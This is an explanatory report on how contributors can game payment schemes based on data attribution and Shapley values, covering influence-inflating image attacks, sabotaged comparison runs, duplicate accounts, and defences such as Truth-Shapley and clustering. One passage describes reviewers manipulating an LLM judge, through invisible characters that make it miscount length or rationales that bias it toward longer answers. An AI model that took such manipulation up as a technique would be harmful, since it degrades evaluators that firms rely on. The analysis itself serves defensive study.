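An example's influence score depends on its gradient, which is large when the model predicts the example badly. For example, TRAK, a relative of influence functions that needs less computation for neural networks, includes the factor $1-p$ in its score, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If $p$ is 99% for an image, the factor is 0.01. If altering a few pixels lowers $p$ to 50%, the factor rises to 0.5, and the image would have 50 times as much influence if the rest of the score stayed the same.

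The Outlier Attack exploits this. The attacker takes a real image, has the current model classify slightly altered versions of it, and keeps the changes that make the model less confident in the correct label. The attacker doesn't change the label. A wrong label would also make the example unusual, but it would tend to harm the model and earn a negative score, and developers would find it more easily.

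An example that scores highly on the old model should still score highly after retraining. Wang and colleagues prove that altering one of $n$ training examples changes the influence scores by an amount that shrinks like $1/n$. Like the derivation of influence scores, the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks don't have, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

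The Shadow Attack requires more knowledge, since the attacker must have data resembling the developer's and know how the developer trains its model. In the experiments, the attacker trained 50 imitation models, each on a different sample of data plus the planned submission, then adjusted the submission's pixels to raise its average attribution score across all 50.

The table shows the manipulation gains.

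| Task and model | Attribution method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, logistic regression | Influence functions | 4.56 | 6.44 |
| Smaller digit images, small neural network | Data Shapley | 2.86 | 1.95 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | TRAK | 4.17 | 5.96 |
| Photographs of objects, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 2.17 | 1.85 |
| Shakespeare, small language model | TRAK | not tested | 2.63 |

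In the paper's main results, the Shadow Attack raised the attacker's pay to at least 200% of the honest share, and the Outlier Attack raised it to between 185% and 643%. The 200% figure isn't a firm minimum, because the Shadow Attack reached only 160% in a further test with more training data. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the two sets of handwritten digits, but they raised the attacker's share by about a third for the photographs, so some of the gain there didn't depend on careful design.

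Paying only for influence on correct predictions did not stop the attack. The team tried this defense in three of the image settings, and the gains still ranged from 2.1 to 8.4.

The Shakespeare test is the closest to written feedback, but it is less convincing as a disguised attack than the image tests, where the changes were barely visible. The attacker replaced 15 characters in a passage with whichever characters most confused the model, and a human reader would probably notice. Someone attacking a pool of rationales would have to keep the writing fluent and the stated reasons plausible, and nobody has tested an attack like that.

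### Influence and benefit

A submission has high measured influence if the scoring method finds that the model's outputs respond strongly to it, but it is beneficial only if it helps the model do its real work better. Paying only for top ranks widens the gap between influence and benefit, because contributors earn money for their successes and lose none for the harm they do.

Suppose a firm tests a judge on ten cases and, for each case, pays the reviewer whose rationale helped most. Reviewer A's rationale raises the judge's score by 1 point on every case. Reviewer B's raises it by 5 points on four cases and lowers it by 5 points on the other six. B collects four of the ten payments even though B's rationale lowers the judge's total score by 10 points. If the two rationales' effects are additive, B's leave-one-out score and Shapley value are both −10.

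Paying only for correct predictions doesn't close this gap, because an example can influence a correct prediction that the model would have made without it. Wang and colleagues measured changes in pay but did not report whether the altered examples made the models better or worse.

Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, measured both. They studied federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own data and send a server only the resulting changes to the model. The server scored ten participants by Shapley value. In the main experiments, the attacker was the participant that scored lowest when honest. It added artificial images to its data, giving them labels that its real data lacked. It tuned these images until they pushed the model in roughly the direction the model had last moved, and by an ordinary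 amount.

The attacker's share of the credit rose in all nine combinations of dataset and model. In one, it rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, which moved the attacker from last place to second. In six of the nine, the attacker gained credit while the shared model's accuracy fell by 0.9 to 4.4 points. Accuracy rose in the other three, by 7 points in one case, so the attacker may sometimes have earned part of the credit by supplying artificial images that covered missing categories. These results are more mixed than the researchers' conclusion that the attack preserves accuracy.

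These losses are small enough to escape notice. Deliberate mislabelling, by comparison, caused losses of 6.9 to 13.3 points. Gao and colleagues also tested a standard defence that discards updates unlike the rest. It caught the attacker in at most 2% of rounds, while choosing one of the ten participants at random would have caught the attacker in 10%. The Shadow and Outlier Attacks worked less well in this setting because the server scores a participant's whole update, which dilutes the effect of individual examples.

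In large language models, the link between influence and benefit may be weaker still. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing training examples or changing their weight. A contributor could then raise their score without changing the model much. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that someone acting in bad faith could choose the attribution method that best supports their claim. A firm can reduce this risk by committing to a method before submissions arrive and checking large payments with a second method.

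### Cheating in the comparison runs

When companies train a model together but keep their data private, each company has to take part in the comparison runs that measure how well the model does without parts of the data. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company can cheat in these runs. The final model is finished by then, so the cheating affects only how much each company is paid.

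Any payment rule that satisfies linearity can be written as a weighted sum of coalition values:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N} \beta_i(S)\, v(S).$$

Company $i$ wants the model to do well in runs with a positive weight $\beta_i(S)$ and badly in runs with a negative one. Under the Shapley value, the weight is negative when the company's share of the items in the run is smaller than its share of the whole pool.

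Suppose company A holds two datasets, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and company B holds one, $b$. As in the earlier example, A's data alone is worth 6 points, B's alone is worth 4, and all three datasets together are worth 8. The firm calculates a Shapley value for each dataset and pays each company the sum for its datasets. The table shows how each run affects A's pay.

| Data in the run | Weight in A's pay | Honest result | Result after A cheats |
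|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1, a_2, b$ | +2/3 | 8 | 8 |
| $a_1, a_2$ | +1/3 | 6 | 6 |
| $a_1$ | +1/6 | 3 | 6 |
| $a_2$ | +1/6 | 3 | 6 |
| $a_1, b$ | −1/6 | 6 | 0 |
| $a_2, b$ | −1/6 | 6 | 0 |
| $b$ | −1/3 | 4 | 4 |

If both companies are honest, A earns 5 points and B earns 3. But A can corrupt its data in the two runs that combine one of its datasets with B's. If the model learns nothing in those runs, B's data seems useless unless A contributes everything, and A's pay rises to 7. A can also secretly use both datasets when the firm asks for only one, which raises A's pay to 8 and cuts B's to 0, even though the finished model still depends on B's data.

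Leave-one-out pay is even more vulnerable. If A is honest, its total is (8 − 6) + (8 − 6) = 4. Each subtracted 6 is the value of a run that A can ruin. By reducing both to 0, A can raise its total to 16, twice the value of the whole model.

Zheng and colleagues tested this data overvaluation attack with three companies in each of three settings. Rental companies held data from different regions, finance companies held different facts about the same customers, and medical institutions held results from different tests on different patients. The table lists the manipulation gains.

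| Payment rule | Rental | Finance | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2.39 | 2.06 | 3.10 |
| Leave-one-out | 534 | 56 | 98 |
| Banzhaf | 4.48 | 1.81 | 3.62 |
| Beta Shapley | 1.16 | 1 | 1 |
| Truth-Shapley | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The largest Shapley gain was 210%. The researchers describe the leave-one-out gain as four orders of magnitude, which fits the percentage increase of 53,265% but overstates the change in pay, which rose by a factor of 534. This factor is large partly because the honest score was close to zero. The raw Banzhaf value, which resists self-copying, does worse than the Shapley value in two of the three settings.

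The attack can also harm later models if the firm uses the scores to choose data. In the rental setting, a model trained on the two datasets with the highest Shapley values was 89.9% accurate. After the attack, the firm chose worse datasets and accuracy fell to 83.5%.

### Truth-Shapley

The same paper proposes a rule that removes the incentive to cheat. It rests on a theorem about linear rules. Honest participation is each company's best strategy exactly when two conditions hold:

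1. Runs that include only part of a company's data have no effect on its total pay or on the others' combined pay.
2. In runs that include all of a company's data, a better result never lowers that company's pay or raises the others' combined pay.

The theorem needs an assumption, which is that each company believes its full, honest dataset gives the best model it can help produce.

Truth-Shapley meets the two conditions by calculating pay in two stages. The first stage treats each company as one player and uses only runs in which each company supplies all of its data or none. In the example, A's total is the average of 6 and 4 (8 − 4), which is 5. A takes part in only one comparison run, the one with its own two datasets, and sabotaging that run would reduce its pay. In the second stage, another Shapley calculation divides the 5 points between $a_1$ and $a_2$. This stage uses runs with part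 of A's data, but misreporting there only moves credit from one of A's datasets to the other.

The rule keeps linearity and budget balance. It also keeps symmetry and the dummy axiom, which pays a player its standalone value if it adds that same amount to every group, but these two axioms now apply separately to companies and to the datasets within one company. Zheng and colleagues prove that no other rule satisfies this set of axioms. Under this rule, identical datasets can earn different amounts if different companies own them. Suppose A holds two identical datasets, B holds a third, and having one or more of the three is worth 6 points. Truth-Shapley pays each company 3, so A's datasets earn 1.5 each while B's earns 3.

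Truth-Shapley treats each company as one player, so a company can gain by registering a second one, as in the shell company attack. The paper doesn't discuss this drawback. The remedy for shell companies was to pay for each item separately, but A exploited that same rule in the table. A firm can safely use item-level pay only if it controls the comparison runs itself.

The assumption about honest data also excludes a company that wants to damage the finished model. The calculation still takes a lot of computing, although it needs fewer runs than the ordinary Shapley value. With three companies holding four datasets each, it uses 176 sets of data instead of 4,096.

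### Which conditions hold for written feedback

Contractors often supply feedback in repeated rounds, such as every week, and a judge that stores guidelines from past comments changes little between rounds. Reviewers can therefore submit different kinds of rationale, compare their payments and learn what the scoring method rewards.

Attackers could also plausibly have access to the model. Reviewers read the outputs of the models they assess and can often use the released product, though a firm may keep its judge private. Honest reviewers should also look for cases that a judge gets wrong, but they look for errors that users will encounter, while an attacker invents cases that may never occur. For example, an attacker could fill a slogan with invisible characters so that the judge miscounts its length, then write an accurate rationale about it. A firm can prevent this by choosing the cases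 itself, so that the reviewer can manipulate only the wording of the rationale.

A guessable test set may be the most serious weakness. Neither of the attacks by Wang and colleagues required the actual validation examples. Suppose a reviewer works out that the longer answer is correct in 70% of a firm's test cases. The reviewer could write a rationale instructing the judge to prefer longer answers when in doubt. This could raise measured accuracy and earn Shapley pay, yet make the judge worse wherever that pattern doesn't hold. Reviewers could also leave out sound reasons about anything the test doesn't cover. Burnat and Davidson include such strategic curation among the attacks in their simulated data market.

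A similar problem arises with preference data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) trains reward models on human preferences and weights examples differently. If a firm based pay on such weights, contributors would want to know which target data determined the weights.

Contributors are much less likely to control the comparison runs. A firm that already holds the rationales can remove some and run the judge again without asking anyone. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) proposes this arrangement for people whose documents, such as product reviews, are summarized by a language model. The platform writes and scores every trial summary, so these people can't sabotage a run. Cheating becomes possible again if a contractor keeps its feedback on its own servers, or if the people who write rationales also grade the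 judge. A writer who has to grade how well the judge does without that writer's rationale earns more by grading harshly.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan acknowledge that authors could tailor their documents to raise their value, but they expect this to be difficult because platforms keep their methods secret. The Outlier Attack casts doubt on that defence, because hiding the method does little if people can still query the model. In one image setting, Wang and colleagues scored the same attack with Data Shapley, influence functions and TRAK, without telling the attacker which method the developer used, and found gains between 1.9 and 2.6.

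### Hidden tests and other defences

Hiding the test cases gives better protection, provided the firm also scores the results properly. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, define the value of a set of submissions by how much they raise the log-probability that a model gives to a hidden validation set $T$:

$$v(S) = \log p(T \mid S) - \log p(T).$$

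Scoring a model by the average log-probability it assigns to the correct answers penalizes false confidence, which a simple accuracy score does not. Suppose honest evidence makes a model 70% confident in answers of a certain kind, and 70% of those answers are correct. If a contributor submits the evidence three times and the model treats the copies as independent, its confidence rises to about 93%. Accuracy stays at 70% because the model still picks the same answers, but the average log-probability falls from −0.61 to −0.84, so exaggerating lowers the contributor's pay.

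The researchers prove that, if everyone else is honest, a contributor maximizes expected pay under any semivalue by submitting data that reflects what they know. In their experiments, one of three contributors tried withholding half its data, tripling it, adding noise to the inputs or the answers, and inventing examples. On every dataset, that contributor's average Shapley value was highest when it submitted its data honestly.

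The proof covers Bayesian models, not the usual training of a language model, and requires everyone to agree on a statistical model that connects the submissions to the test answers. It also assumes that each contributor has only one identity, so it offers no protection against splitting. The test answers must come from the agreed model. When Sim and colleagues added enough noise to the test answers, some dishonest submissions scored better than honest ones, because a vaguer model loses less on random answers.

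That last condition is doubtful for much human feedback. Liu and colleagues point out in their work on annotators' contracts that preference comparisons often have no single true label, because people can legitimately disagree. A hidden test is more reliable when the answers can be checked, as with the length of a slogan.

A firm with a fixed budget can multiply all scores by a constant that it announces in advance. But if it normalizes the scores afterwards to fit the budget, a contributor's own submission affects the divisor and the proof no longer applies. A firm without trusted test cases can use part of each contributor's data to test the other contributors' data. It must not use contributors' own test data to calculate their pay, or they can inflate their scores by making the two parts of their data match.

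A firm could also look for submissions that seem designed to attract credit. In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) give each training example a self-influence score, which measures how unusual it is in the model's internal representation. On a standard set of photographs, checking the 20% of examples with the highest scores found 94.1% of the wrong labels. The method can also guarantee that some rankings will survive small changes in the training data, and did so for 68.7% of the pairs of examples tested. But Li, Li and Chen did not test it against crafted submissions, and the Outlier Attack leaves every label correct. A firm that withheld pay from unusual submissions would also penalize a reviewer who had found a rare but real flaw.

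## Grouping suspected copies before paying

Sealed batches stop reviewers from copying one another, but Reviewer B can still submit the same rationale from two accounts before the deadline and collect 3.33 points instead of 3. Burnat and Davidson propose that the firm first look for such copies and count each group as a single player. They call the resulting payment rule a quotient semivalue because a quotient, in mathematics, is a structure in which equivalent items count as one.

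### From submissions to payments

The calculation has five steps:

1. Compare the submissions and link every pair that looks like two versions of the same work. The evidence can be a similarity score above a threshold $\theta$, a shared source file, a watermark or a licence record.
2. Put linked submissions in one cluster. If X matches Y and Y matches Z, all three go into the same cluster, even if X and Z look nothing alike.
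3. Choose a standard representative of each cluster. The firm can keep one of several identical texts, keep a fixed number of texts, keep them all but cap their total weight in training, or keep only the text with a trusted origin.
4. Calculate a semivalue with the clusters as players, using only their representatives to measure $v$.
5. Divide each cluster's pay among the accounts in it.

If $\varphi_k$ is the semivalue of cluster $k$ and $a_{i,k}$ is account $i$'s share of that cluster, the account earns

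$$p_i = \sum_k a_{i,k}\,\varphi_k .$$

The third step matters because ten copies in one cluster could otherwise influence a model ten times as much as one copy, which would change the cluster's measured value. If the firm calculates pay from the representatives but then trains its final model on the raw submissions, the duplicates still distort that model.

In the running example, A's and B's rationales are worth 6 and 4 points separately and 8 together. If B submits a copy of B's own rationale, there are still two clusters, worth 5 and 3 points, and B's two accounts share the 3, so the copy earns B nothing extra. If B copies A's rationale instead, A and B each have an account in the cluster worth 5. If that cluster's points are divided equally, A gets 2.5 and B gets 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, slightly more than the 5.33 B would get from the same theft under the ordinary Shapley value. Clustering therefore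 doesn't prevent theft unless the fifth step uses evidence of who wrote the text.

### Exact and approximate protection

Burnat and Davidson prove that a manipulation has no effect on a contributor's total pay if two conditions hold:

1. The manipulation leaves the clusters and their representatives as they were.
2. In every cluster, the contributor's accounts together hold the same share as the contributor's one honest account would have held.

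The contributor's total pay can't change, because the first condition keeps the value of every cluster the same, whichever semivalue the firm uses, and the second keeps the contributor's share of each cluster the same.

When the conditions fail, a more general theorem limits the damage:

$$|\text{change in total pay}| \;\leq\; A + L + D + 2K\eta .$$

Each term corresponds to a different source of error:

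- $A$, allocation leakage, is the pay at stake when extra accounts change the contributor's share of a cluster.
- $L$, escaped value, is the value of clusters that altered copies form when the firm fails to link them to the original.
- $D$, drift, is the change in the value of the contributor's original clusters.
- $\eta$ is the largest error in estimating any cluster's value, and $K$ is the number of clusters after the manipulation.

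Suppose B submits a reworded copy of B's own rationale that gives the judge nothing new, but the firm doesn't recognize it as a copy. The original and the copy now form separate clusters worth 1.67 points each. The copy's value is the escaped value, 1.67, and the drop in the original's value is the drift, 3 − 1.67 = 1.33. The theorem therefore limits the change to 3 points, but B gains only 0.33. The limit is nine times too high because it adds the escaped value and the drift, which mostly cancel out. It is better for finding the source of a leak than for estimating its size. It also doesn't cover normalized pay without further assumptions about how much the scores' total can change.

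### DataMarket-Gym

Burnat and Davidson tested the rule in DataMarket-Gym, their simulated market for training data. Eight providers each held 60 examples from an artificial four-class classification task. A dataset's value was the test accuracy of a simple classifier (logistic regression) trained on it. One provider attacked by splitting its examples among three accounts without overlap, or by spreading either exact or slightly altered duplicates over several accounts. The table shows average manipulation gains over 50 random seeds.

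| Payment rule | Disjoint split | Exact duplicates | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Shapley | 1.60 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Clustered Shapley, by similarity or source label | 1.61 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Clustered Shapley, owners known | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Clustering removed the profit from duplicates. The paper attributes the small shortfall below 1 to estimation noise, but at about four standard errors it looks systematic. Clustering did not protect against the disjoint split, because no example in one account resembled an example in another, so the three accounts still counted as three players. Of the clustered rules, only the one with known owners protected against all three attacks, and it relies on ownership information that a real firm lacks, though it is available in a simulation.

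The leave-one-out averages are hard to interpret because their standard errors range from 0.36 to 0.47. The paper describes these gains as large and unstable, but the numbers support only "unstable". Even without clustering, the raw Banzhaf value did surprisingly well, as all three attacks lowered the attacker's pay. A firm that can let its total payout vary might therefore prefer it to clustering as a defence against these attacks. A firm with a fixed budget would have to normalize the scores, which can make splitting and copying profitable again. The experiment didn't include normalized Banzhaf pay.

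In the slogan example, A makes a disjoint split by putting "count the characters" in one account and "reject anything over 100" in another. No similarity score would link those two instructions. Burnat and Davidson suggest combining their method with the Faithful Group Shapley Value, treating each cluster as one item. Owners then gain nothing by moving clusters between accounts, but A can still create more clusters by dividing one idea into several.

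### When honest people look like copies

A clustering method can put versions of the same work in different clusters (a false split) or put independent work in the same cluster (a false merge). To compare these errors, Burnat and Davidson took the correct links between accounts, removed some at random and added wrong ones. They then measured how much someone could gain by submitting near-duplicates when pay was divided equally within each cluster.

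| Correct links removed | No wrong links | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 2.46 |
| 40% | 1.13 | 1.36 | 1.59 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

The percentages in the column headings are the chance that the method links two unrelated contributions. The ordinary Shapley value gave a gain of 1.71 in this test, so at 20% the firm would have done better without clustering. Losing 40% of the correct links did less harm than wrongly linking 5% of unrelated pairs. But the experiment removed links at random, while a real copier would look for a way of rewording that always escapes detection.

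False merges do so much harm because of how the firm divides the cluster's pay. Suppose a cluster contains $g$ honest accounts and one manipulator. With equal division, the manipulator's share rises from $1/(g+1)$ to $h/(g+h)$ when they use $h$ accounts, so their gain from that cluster is

$$G = \frac{h(g+1)}{g+h}.$$

With $n = g+1$ contributors, this equals $nh/(n+h-1)$, the upper limit on the gain from splitting under the ordinary Shapley value. Merging everyone is therefore the worst case for the firm. If all eight providers end up in one cluster and the attacker has three accounts, the formula gives a gain of 2.4, close to the 2.46 in the table.

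Splitting a cluster's pay according to how many distinct examples each account supplied reduces the damage. In a separate run with 20% false merges, this cut the gain for near-duplicates from 1.80 to 1.38, and for a disjoint split from 1.82 to 0.84. But the rule requires a clear owner for every example the firm keeps. If five accounts submit the same sentence and the firm keeps one copy, someone has to decide which account owns it.

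This is a routine problem for rationales, because several people often explain the same comparison. In the earlier example of five reviewers who independently give the same reason, clustering with equal division pays the same as the ordinary Shapley value, before and after one of them submits the reason again from a second account. So when honest people agree completely, clustering neither hurts them nor discourages copying.

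Grouping works worse when reviewers only partly agree. If the firm mistakes A's and B's rationales for copies and keeps only A's, the cluster is worth 6 points and each reviewer gets 3. A loses 2 points of pay, and the calculation ignores B's contribution. If the firm groups the rationales but keeps both texts, the cluster is worth 8 points and each reviewer gets 4. B can then submit a copy from a second account and collect two thirds of the cluster's value, or 5.33 points. This raises B's pay by a third, compared with a ninth under the ordinary Shapley value.

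False links become a bigger problem as the pool grows, because they chain together. A judge that draws on 50 rationales has 1,225 pairs to compare. If the firm wrongly links 5% of pairs at random, it creates about 61 false links, enough to join most of the pool into one cluster.

### Choosing a threshold

Setting the similarity threshold $\theta$ too low merges independent contributors, and setting it too high misses altered copies. Burnat and Davidson measured similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent an image or text. Their score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

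They tried near-duplicate attacks on real images and texts, with four providers holding 50 examples each and ten random seeds.

| Data | Gain under ordinary Shapley | Thresholds at which clustering worked | Gain at other thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, news articles | 1.72 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 1.78 at 0.95 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 1.90 | 0.78 to 0.90 | 2.02 at 0.50; 1.92 at 0.95 |
| STL-10, photographs | 1.00 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 2.00 at 0.65; 1.70 at 0.75 |

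Strict thresholds worked for photographs but failed for text because the experiment made its near-duplicates by adding random noise of a fixed size to the embeddings. The photographs' embeddings were about 28 units long, so the noise hardly changed their direction, and an altered copy still had a similarity of about 0.9998 to the original. The text embeddings were only 1 unit long, so the same noise cut the similarity to about 0.92.

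Nobody reworded any text in this experiment. The upper limit of about 0.92 reflects the amount of noise the researchers chose, so a firm can't assume the same range would work for paraphrased rationales.

The paper also gives a way to predict a safe range of thresholds before the firm pays anyone. The firm simulates how often accounts would chain together at each threshold and measures how similar typical altered copies are to their originals. Burnat and Davidson fixed the range before running the attack only for the STL-10 dataset, and the prediction held. But near-duplicates earned nothing extra on STL-10 even under the ordinary Shapley value, so this test confirmed only that low thresholds can create a problem where there was none.

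### Recognizing a reworded rationale

People are poor at spotting machine-written paraphrases. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2026) describes a study in which people identified paraphrases by GPT-3, an early large language model, with 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The best automatic detector had an F1 score of 66%, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

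Software does better when it can compare a text with its possible source. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), a report on a series of plagiarism-detection contests, notes that the reworded paragraphs in the 2025 contest were fairly easy to find using simple embedding similarity. The organizers considered that contest unrealistic, and their new version also includes paragraphs that merge several sources and single sources expanded into several paragraphs. Someone who copies rationales could use either trick. Even in the 2025 contest, according to *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025), every system did worst on paraphrases that the language model wrote from complex instructions.

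False alarms are probably the bigger obstacle for a firm that pays by cluster. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026) tested several detectors on the 2025 contest data and on pairs of news articles about the same topic. Four of them had F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.90 on the contest data but flagged 30% to 71% of the news pairs. Rationales about the same comparison also share a topic, and often quote the same answer. If a detector flagged them at a similar rate, that rate would be well above the level at which clustering did more harm than good in DataMarket-Gym.

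A newer embedding model doesn't solve this by itself. *SPARTA* (2025) used one and tuned the similarity threshold on pairs that people had labelled, but about a third of the pairs that passed the chosen threshold of 0.825 were not paraphrases. *PTEB* (2025) also observes that changing a single word can shift the embedding of a short sentence disproportionately. The explanations in *HelpSteer3-Preference* are short, at 10 to 50 words.

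### Different people, same chatbot

Two reviewers who have never seen each other's work can also submit nearly the same text if both asked a language model to write it. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed contractors on projects in which people rate and criticize ChatGPT's answers. Two of them said people had lost the work for using AI. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI. According to an internal document, the people who check contractors' work should judge the overall pattern of a person's writing and not use AI detectors, because they are unreliable.

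Estimates of how many survey participants use language models vary widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded how 250 people filled in an online survey in mid-2025. They suspected participants who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, or who admitted using a language model. On the same five-minute survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. They could not confirm who had used a model.

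Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but the rate was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. On Prolific, there were no suspected cases among 50 participants who were simply asked not to use AI.

Researchers who collect written answers face the same problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 of them in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected free text from online workers, 44 had seen answers they attributed to language models. About a third of those 44 had noticed strong similarity between different workers' answers, the same evidence a clustering method would use.

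In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected machine-written answers had an average similarity of 0.535 to one another, compared with 0.347 for the rest. Using different chatbots may not make answers much less similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the earlier paper compared these answers with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to differ more. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) instead compared models with people, and found an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between people.

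Clustering would make such reviewers share the pay for one rationale. That seems reasonable, since the firm could have asked the chatbot itself. The firm could also add a chatbot's rationale to the pool before calculating anyone's contribution. If the chatbot's text matched A's, A would earn nothing and B would earn only the 2 points that B's rationale adds to the chatbot's. But A would earn nothing even if A had thought of the reason without help.

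Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, apply a similar idea to multiple-choice labels. They measure how often two workers agree on the same question, then subtract how often they agree across two different questions to which a language model gave the same answer. Workers who copy the model agree about equally often in both cases, so they score close to zero. The method works under the tested conditions when workers sometimes answer honestly and otherwise copy the model or guess. The firm may need to check many answers itself if workers combine their own judgment with the model's answer in cleverer ways. The researchers offer only a heuristic extension to written text.

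### Knowing who owns an account

Burnat and Davidson point out that the firm can receive identical submissions from one person with two accounts or from two people who agree. It cannot tell these cases apart by analyzing the texts, so it needs evidence about the people.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explains why such evidence is hard to get without a trusted authority. It considers computers that know one another only through messages. One of them can check that two others are distinct by setting a task that a single computer couldn't do, such as solving two hard puzzles in a short time. But the task must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with ten times that computer's resources can pass as ten computers. And unless everyone takes the test at once, an attacker can reuse the same resources to pass it any number of times.

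Having existing members vouch for new ones doesn't prevent false identities. If a newcomer needs $q$ vouchers, any $q$ dishonest members can admit as many false identities as they like. Even one weak attacker can create several if the honest members don't check newcomers at the same time. With 100 honest members and $q = 5$, the attacker can present a different identity to each of 20 groups of five and get all 20 admitted. Douceur concludes that without a central authority, false identities are always possible unless participants have nearly equal resources and coordinate their checks across the whole system.

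A skills test for reviewers has the same weaknesses. Someone who passes can pass again under another name, and if a chatbot can do the test, one person can take many at once. "Pseudonym parties", where people meet in person to prove that they are distinct, avoid both weaknesses because nobody can be in two places at the same time. *Identity Amortization* (2026) lists them among the methods that tie identities to physically present people. They would be awkward for a firm whose reviewers live in 77 countries and regions.

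An annotation firm can act as the central authority, so Douceur's result doesn't rule out effective identity checks. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that he gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice, this takes manual or in-person checks, and the authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities. A firm could instead give new accounts little work until they have built a record. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites research showing that when pseudonyms are easy to create, a community has to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient because many of them are honest.

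There is little public evidence about the checks that annotation platforms use. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article about people who train AI systems, describes an offer from Mercor that required one worker to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. These measures make it harder to work under an invented name, but the article doesn't show how well they detect one person running several accounts.

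Network addresses can reveal some connections. Xu and Malkin found that 40.8% of their Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, while none of their Prolific participants did. They suggest this may indicate coordination. It doesn't prove common ownership, since people in the same office or on the same private network can have related addresses.

A background check can show that two accounts belong to different people, but one person may be paying the other to submit rationales. The known-owner results from DataMarket-Gym assume that the firm knows who controls each account.

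## Numerai: paying forecasters for what they add to a shared model

Numerai is a hedge fund that trades on stock predictions from outside forecasters. One person can submit predictions under several names, and Numerai doesn't need to know who uses each name, because it pays in proportion to the money staked on a prediction. Most of the pay depends on how much the prediction adds to everyone else's. In August 2026, Numerai paid out $356,930 in NMR, its own cryptocurrency.

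### Stakes and losses

Forecasters train models on encrypted market data from Numerai and submit predictions each round. They can stake NMR on a submission, which locks up the money until scoring ends. Numerai averages the staked submissions, weighted by stake, into a single prediction called the Meta Model, which the fund trades on. Forecasters earn more NMR if their score is positive and lose part of their stake if it is negative. Numerai destroys the lost NMR instead of keeping it. Numerai also scores unstaked submissions but gives them no weight in the Meta Model.

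According to Numerai's *Staking*, stakes separate good-faith predictions from noise, which sometimes scores well by luck. Random predictions score about zero on average, so if gains and losses are symmetrical, people who stake on them can expect no profit and risk losing money. Stakes do little to discourage extra accounts, because the minimum is only 0.1 NMR per round and a forecaster can split the same money among many accounts.

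A large stake also doesn't prove skill. One participant in the discussion under Numerai's 2023 forum post *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* calculated that the forecasters with the 50 largest stakes controlled 63.3% of the Meta Model, and that 33 of them had done worse than average over the previous year. Those 33 controlled 48.7% of the Meta Model. Another participant warned that large compulsory bets can ruin good forecasters too. For example, someone who alternately gains 60% and loses 50% has an average return of +5%, but loses a fifth of their money every two rounds.

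### From correlation to contribution

The simplest score, CORR, measures how well a submission correlates with the target, which is based on each stock's later return. Let $p$ be the predictions, converted to ranks and rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let $t$ be the target, centred on zero. Numerai's *Definitions* gives the formula as

$$CORR = \text{corr}\big(p^{1.5},\, t^{1.5}\big),$$

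where the powers keep each number's sign and give extreme predictions more weight.

CORR pays for accuracy even when everyone submits the same accurate prediction. Numerai therefore introduced Meta Model Contribution (MMC). The first version, which Numerai's *MMC(2)* describes briefly, removed each forecaster from the Meta Model and measured how much worse it became. This was a leave-one-out score. Numerai then changed the method. It now subtracts from $p$ the part that the Meta Model $m$ already explains, and scores the remainder. In the current version, set out in Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)*, the score over $n$ stocks is

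$$MMC = \frac{1}{n}\, t^{\top}\!\left(p - \frac{p^{\top} m}{m^{\top} m}\, m\right).$$

Someone who submits the Meta Model itself scores exactly zero.

Numerai's founder, Richard Craib, asked how much the Meta Model's correlation with the target would change if a forecaster's stake rose slightly. Numerai reports that a participant derived the same formula from this question by letting the increase shrink to zero. MMC therefore measures the value of adding slightly more of a prediction to a Meta Model that already contains everyone's submissions, including the forecaster's own.

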